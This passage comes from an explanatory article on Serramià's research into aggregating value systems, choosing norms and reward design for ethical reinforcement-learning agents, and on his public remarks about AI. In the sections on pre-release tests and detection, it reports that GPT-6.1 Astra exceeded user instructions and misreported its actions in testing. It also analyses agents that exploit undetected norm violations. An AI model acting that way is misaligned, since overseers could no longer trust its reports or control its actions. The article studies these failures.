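| 2 | 0.5, the mean | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| ∞ (egalitarian) | 0.6, halfway between the extremes | 1.1 | 0.4 |

At p = 1, the result would still be 0.3 if the third person answered 0.4 instead of 1.0. At p = ∞, the second person's view makes no difference, and the third person has a reason to exaggerate. If the third person's true weight were 0.7, an honest answer would give a result of 0.45, while answering 1.0 would give 0.6.

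Lera-Leri and colleagues applied the method to 34 countries, using the same European survey questions on religion, adoption by homosexual couples and divorce that Serramià used for choosing norms. With countries weighted by population, the preference for religiosity over permissiveness is 0.44 at p = 1 and 0.58 at p = ∞. The second figure is the midpoint between Georgia (0.94) and the Czech Republic (0.22), so population doesn't affect it, and neither do the views of the other 32 countries as long as they fall between those two.

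The choice of p can also change which norm is chosen, even when nobody's opinion changes. If the population-weighted results go into Serramià's formula for scoring norms, permitting adoption by homosexual couples scores about 0.11 at p = 1 and about -0.12 at p = ∞. Europe would therefore permit it at p = 1 and prohibit it at p = ∞.

This result makes the word "egalitarian" misleading. The paper links p = ∞ to John Rawls's concern for the worst-off, but here the worst-off are those whose opinions lie furthest from the consensus. They may be a vulnerable minority or the people who most want to restrict such a minority.

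### Guidelines for choosing a method

Serramià's latest known paper on the subject is his 2025 one with Abia Alonso and Eduardo Alonso. They argue that Lera-Leri's method was the only one published so far, that nobody had worked out which uses it suits, and that different decisions call for different methods. The paper does not propose a new algorithm. Abia Alonso says it won a best student paper award at its workshop.

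One choice is whether to allow for people interpreting the same value differently. Some people associate security with gun control and others with owning a gun. Averaging their judgements could produce a notion of security that nobody holds. Abia Alonso and colleagues suggest grouping people with similar interpretations, or splitting the value into "public security" and "personal security" so that people disagree about priorities instead. They also consider deliberation, in which a citizens' panel agrees on a shared value system through discussion. Deliberation needs no survey data, but the same panel might reach a different result on another day, and groupthink can distort the outcome.

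They recommend p = 1 for a high-turnout vote by a representative population, and p = ∞ for decisions that matter greatly to a few people, such as replacing stairs with ramps. For participatory budgets in which richer residents vote more, they recommend a value in between, to give the underrepresented poor more influence. This last recommendation is doubtful, because raising p helps people with unusual views, and poorer residents' views may not be unusual. The influence weights wᵢ would correct the imbalance directly, provided that the data include some poorer residents.

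The most promising idea from Serramià and his co-authors is minimal decision divergence, in which an aggregation method could measure the distance between two people by how much their decisions differ. People with similar value systems can still make different decisions. In Serramià's litter example, someone who gives civility 1.3 times the weight of timeliness would choose the same norm as someone who gives it 4.9 times the weight, while someone who gives it 1.2 times the weight would choose no norm. For a participatory budget, the method would work out which projects each resident would fund, given their value system, and look for the consensus that departs least from those choices. The researchers warn that methods tailored in this way may take too much computation, and they leave building one to future work.

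### Several agreements in place of one

Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, question whether there should be a single consensus. Criado is Serramià's former co-author from King's. In their method, a software agent represents each person, so the people themselves don't negotiate. The agent holds the person's value system and limits on how far it may move. At each step, an agent shifts towards the agents it is linked to, while a pull towards its starting point keeps it from drifting too far. Links break when two agents are further apart than either one's limit allows. The population eventually settles into groups, each with its own agreed value system.

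Serramià and his co-authors tried this on 876 participants in a consultation on energy policy in Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality. The tightest limits produced 45 groups, many with only one member, and looser limits produced 8, 3 and finally 1. They preferred the 8 groups, which served people nearly as well as the 45. One of the 8 ranked the policy of becoming the Netherlands' sustainable energy provider first out of six, and another ranked it last. In the European survey data, a middle setting produced two groups, one mainly of western countries and the other mainly of eastern countries, plus Italy and Portugal.

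Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues report substantially better individual utilities than Lera-Leri's method in both cases. They give no overall percentage, but show the whole distribution shifting, with fewer people far from the agreement that applies to them. Part of the gain is automatic, because agreements can always fit smaller groups more closely, and 876 groups of one would fit perfectly. The utility measure also favours the new method. Utility falls with the *square* of the distance from a person's own view, and the new method minimises that squared distance within each group, whereas Lera-Leri's utilitarian version minimises plain distance.

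The limits are meant to express how far people are willing to concede, but they were set from the spread of distances in the data, without asking anyone. They are presented as a way to put minimal decision divergence into practice, but they restrict how far apart value systems can be, which, as the litter example shows, isn't the same as keeping decisions close. A municipality that has to adopt one energy policy must still choose between the eight groups, unless they live in different areas. Knowing that there are eight groups is still useful, since a single average would have hidden them.

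### Learning values from behaviour

All these aggregation methods need each person's value system in numbers, and surveys are a slow way to get them. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) try to infer value systems from what people do. They cite Serramià's norm selection as a prominent use of such systems. They combine inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goals that would explain observed behaviour, with comparisons between courses of action to learn both what each value means in a given setting and how much weight an agent gives it. They tested this approach in simulations of firefighting and of drivers choosing routes through a road network modelled on Shanghai's.

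*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to groups. Each agent reports which of two behaviours it prefers overall and which better serves each value. From these answers, the algorithm learns one shared meaning for each value while grouping like-minded agents into clusters and learning how each cluster weights the values. It assumes near-consensus on what the values mean, which rules out cases like the dispute over guns and security.

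Behaviour is an ambiguous guide to what people value, because many different goals can explain the same action. In an example from Serramià's privacy papers, a user who accepts a request in order to hear the weather forecast may look like someone who doesn't care about privacy. Asking people to compare behaviours avoids some of this ambiguity, but it brings back the need to ask them questions.

Víctor Abia Alonso has developed aggregation methods from different mathematical accounts of morality and is now looking for values inside AI models. If his interpretability project succeeds, it could supply some of the judgements that decision-makers now have to make up, such as the civility score of 0.8 for cleaning up litter. Somebody would still have to check those judgements against what people think and ask people how much each value matters to them.

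## What has he said in public about AI, and how does it hold up?

Serramià has said little about AI outside his research papers. His known public statements come mainly from two short Spanish texts: his speech on collecting his research award on 25 October 2023, and a two-page profile in the awards catalogue that Fundación BBVA published that year. FIB-UPC noted in November 2023 that the foundation also has a video interview with him on its YouTube channel.

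In the speech and the profile, he worries about harmful decisions by AI systems that already exist or soon could. He doesn't say in either whether AI could wipe out humanity, when it might match human abilities or whether companies should pause its development.

### Morality and formulas

Serramià told the catalogue in 2023 that AI "has no morality behind it" and is "simply optimising a mathematical formula". He concluded that people must control its development, or it may make harmful decisions in situations nobody expected. The profile mentions algorithms that already guide medical diagnoses, lending and entry at borders.

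The remark about formulas is a fair description of how developers train most AI systems, and of how Serramià's own program chooses norms, by maximising a sum. But a system that optimises a formula can still behave well if the formula rewards the right things. A paper he co-authored the previous year depends on this idea.

It is harder to say whether today's language models have "no morality behind" them. Training pushes a model towards a high score, but we can't infer from that what the model learns along the way. Abia Alonso's search for representations of moral values inside such models would be pointless if we knew there were none. But a model could represent a value without acting on it, so Serramià's practical conclusion doesn't depend on whether these representations exist.

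### Tests before release

In the speech, Serramià compared AI to medicine. He said we wouldn't sell a drug without knowing its side effects, and that we need to know an AI system's possible ethical implications before deploying it, and to prevent unwanted effects. He described his own research as part of that prevention. His method for choosing norms doesn't predict what agents will do, so it can't replace the equivalent of a drug trial.

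Events have partly supported the comparison. In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The Indian news agency IANS reported in *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) that the tests found the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to report accurately what it had done. Tests before release can therefore catch serious faults. But OpenAI decided for itself whether to release the model, whereas a drug company needs a regulator's approval. Drug trials also test the same substance that patients later take, while an AI agent may meet situations that no tester thought of.

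### Weapons

In 2023, Serramià was particularly worried about military use of AI. "Do we want an algorithm to decide whether or not to shoot a human?" he asked in the profile. He said this would bring endless dangers, from killing an innocent person to the technology falling into the wrong hands.

These two dangers need different remedies. Better norms might make a weapon less likely to kill the wrong person. But they can't help if the wrong people own the weapon, because those owners would choose the norms, and the weapon could then be perfectly aligned with *their* values. Keeping weapons from such people is a matter of law and arms control, which Serramià's research doesn't cover. He also stopped short of calling for a ban.

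After 13 years of discussion, governments agreed at a UN conference in Geneva in November 2026 to begin developing international rules for autonomous weapons. They left open whether the rules will be legally binding, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

### Europe

Serramià ended his speech by calling Europe's values one of its great heritages. He said Europe had chosen to lead research on ethics and AI, "but there are still few of us and we are late". He wanted the many intelligent applications that Europeans develop to share "our European values".

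He gave no figures for how late, but he seems to have meant that research was behind deployment, since he had just said that AI was already in wide use. European law is also behind. In July 2026 the EU postponed its AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay doesn't show that Serramià was right about research, which may have moved faster than the law.

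The phrase "our European values" is harder to defend, and the best evidence against it comes from his own field. His method gave opposite results for Sweden and Albania on adoption by homosexual couples, and Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues found two groups of European countries with different value systems. An application can't share the values of both groups where they conflict, so its developers would have to choose between them or let it behave differently in different countries. He couldn't be expected to cover such details in a speech of thanks, but his research has shown that they can change the result.

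### Will agents obey the norms?

Serramià's most important claim in the speech is that if agents respect the norms he designs, they are sure to act in line with our values. His comparison with speed limits shows the weakness of this claim. Many drivers know the limit and break it anyway, so the authorities need cameras and fines as well as a well-chosen limit. Serramià's method for choosing norms includes no equivalent way to enforce them.

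He did say "if", and he called his and his colleagues' research only "a grain of sand" towards ethical AI. Still, the condition covers a large part of the problem. In *Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir distinguish designing protocols that fit an organisation's values from training its members to respect those values, and describe both as difficult. Choosing norms is part of the design task.

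Serramià had already helped with the training half. In *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022) look for a way to make ethical behaviour the most rewarding option for an agent that learns by trial and error. Such an agent gradually settles on a policy, which specifies what to do in each situation. The best policy collects the most reward over time.

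The first step is to turn a moral value into rewards. The paper defines a value as a set of norms plus a function that scores actions from -1 to 1. The agent loses a point whenever it breaks a norm (R_N) and gains up to a point for a praiseworthy action (R_E). An action that is bad but permitted costs nothing. The second step adds these ethical rewards to R₀, the reward for the agent's own task:

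R = R₀ + w × (R_N + R_E)

The weight w sets how much ethics counts. If it's too low, the agent will do better by breaking the norms and accepting the penalties. The algorithm therefore looks for the weight above which every best policy is "ethical-optimal". Such a policy breaks no norm, earns as much as possible for praiseworthy actions, and does as well at the agent's own task as those two conditions allow. The algorithm first finds all the policies that would be best at some weight, then takes the two with the highest ethical totals and calculates the weight at which the more ethical one overtakes the other.

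The example is again about litter. An agent on its way to work finds garbage blocking its path. It can throw the garbage aside, which may hit another agent, or take it to a bin, which is slower. It gets 20 points for reaching its destination and loses 1 for each step before that. It also loses an ethical point for hitting the other agent and gains one for using the bin. Each of three policies is best at some weight on the ethical points. Using the bin adds only 0.24 to a policy's total because later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

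| Policy | Total for the agent's own task | Ethical total | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncivil: throw the garbage aside regardless | 4.67 | -0.50 | below 5.2 |
| Rule-abiding: never throw it at the other agent | 1.43 | 0.12 | between 5.2 and 7 |
| Ethical: take it to the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

Rodriguez-Soto and his co-authors set the weight at 7.1 and trained an agent with Q-learning, a standard algorithm. The agent learned to take the garbage to the bin, and its rewards stabilised in fewer than 1,500 rounds. One sentence in the paper gives the weight as 0.71, which must be a misprint, because the uncivil policy would score higher at that weight. They also prove that a suitable weight exists for any value and any environment with a finite number of situations, as long as ethical behaviour is possible there.

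This answers the compliance objection because the agent no longer needs to be obedient. It obeys because obeying earns the most reward. But the table also shows that the ethical policy earns almost nine tenths less reward than the uncivil policy on the agent's own task.

### What the proof assumes

The condition that ethical behaviour must be possible is stricter than it sounds, because a single policy must both break no norms and earn the highest total for praiseworthy actions that any policy could earn. Suppose an agent could take two loads of garbage to the bin only by hitting somebody on the way, and otherwise could take just one. Ignoring the discount for later rewards, hitting somebody would earn 2 − 1 = 1 ethical point, the same as taking one load without hitting anyone. If hitting somebody let the agent take three loads, it would score higher. The proof excludes such conflicts between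 obeying norms and doing praiseworthy things, which are where people most need guidance.

The designer must also know and control the agent's rewards. If every reward for the agent's own task were ten times as large, the weight would have to be above 70. A company training its own robot can calculate this, but a road authority can't do so for cars whose software it has never seen, and Serramià's norms are meant to be useful in that situation. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead suggests keeping the rewards for different values separate and choosing policies that meet a minimum standard on each. This keeps the trade-offs visible if priorities change, but it still requires someone who can train the agent.

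A third assumption is that the agent finds the best policy. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), which restates the method, says the guarantee applies once the agent's policy is a good enough approximation of the best one. In the garbage example, the approximation must be very close, because at a weight of 7.1 the ethical policy's combined total is only about 0.01 higher than the rule-abiding policy's. A small learning error could lead the agent to settle on the wrong policy. A higher weight would widen the gap, but the paper recommends the lowest weight that works because it changes the agent's original task the least.

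The 2022 method handles one moral value at a time. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) extends it to several. Both of Serramià's doctoral supervisors worked on that paper, but he did not. In its example, an autonomous vehicle learns to respect safety, comfort and achievement, and its behaviour changes with how the designer ranks them.

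### Language models

Companies also use reinforcement learning to train large language models, but the 2022 guarantee doesn't apply to them. The algorithm has to compute which policies are best at each weight, which is feasible for a small game with two agents and some garbage. For a language model, the situation includes the whole conversation and any files or websites the model can access, so nobody could do the calculation. There is also no way to show that training has found the best policy rather than one that did well on the training tasks.

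Detection is another problem. In the game, the system detects every broken norm. If it detected only half of the hits, then at a weight of 7.1 the uncivil policy would score about 2.9 and the ethical one about 2.3, so the agent would learn to throw garbage at people. A much higher weight would correct this, but even a huge penalty can't discourage a type of violation that is never detected. A model that misreports its own actions, as GPT-6.1 Astra did in tests, makes violations harder to detect.

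Even a perfectly obedient agent needs guidance where no norm applies. OpenAI addressed this on 29 October 2026 in a revision of its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. The new version is built on five values. The foundation is faithfulness to what people intend, and the others are avoiding harm, being honest and open, supporting people's agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revision drops much of the detailed style guidance but keeps firm safety boundaries and a chain of command for conflicting instructions.

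Serramià's method uses values to choose the norms, so the agent needs only the norms. OpenAI gives its models both values and norms, and relies on them to apply the values. This covers more situations but is harder to check, since two reasonable readers can disagree about what a value such as care requires. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of its examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Serramià's approach would at least require OpenAI to state how much each value counts when values conflict. It would also raise the question of why a company should choose the values when there are methods for combining those of many people.

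In the 2023 profile, Serramià said that the field of applying ethics to AI had "only just begun" and called alignment "still an open problem". The first remark slightly understates the field's age, since his own 2022 paper cites a 2005 survey of approaches to artificial morality. The second is still true. OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully meet its revised Model Spec and that it is exploring new training methods to help them absorb the Spec's principles, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report.
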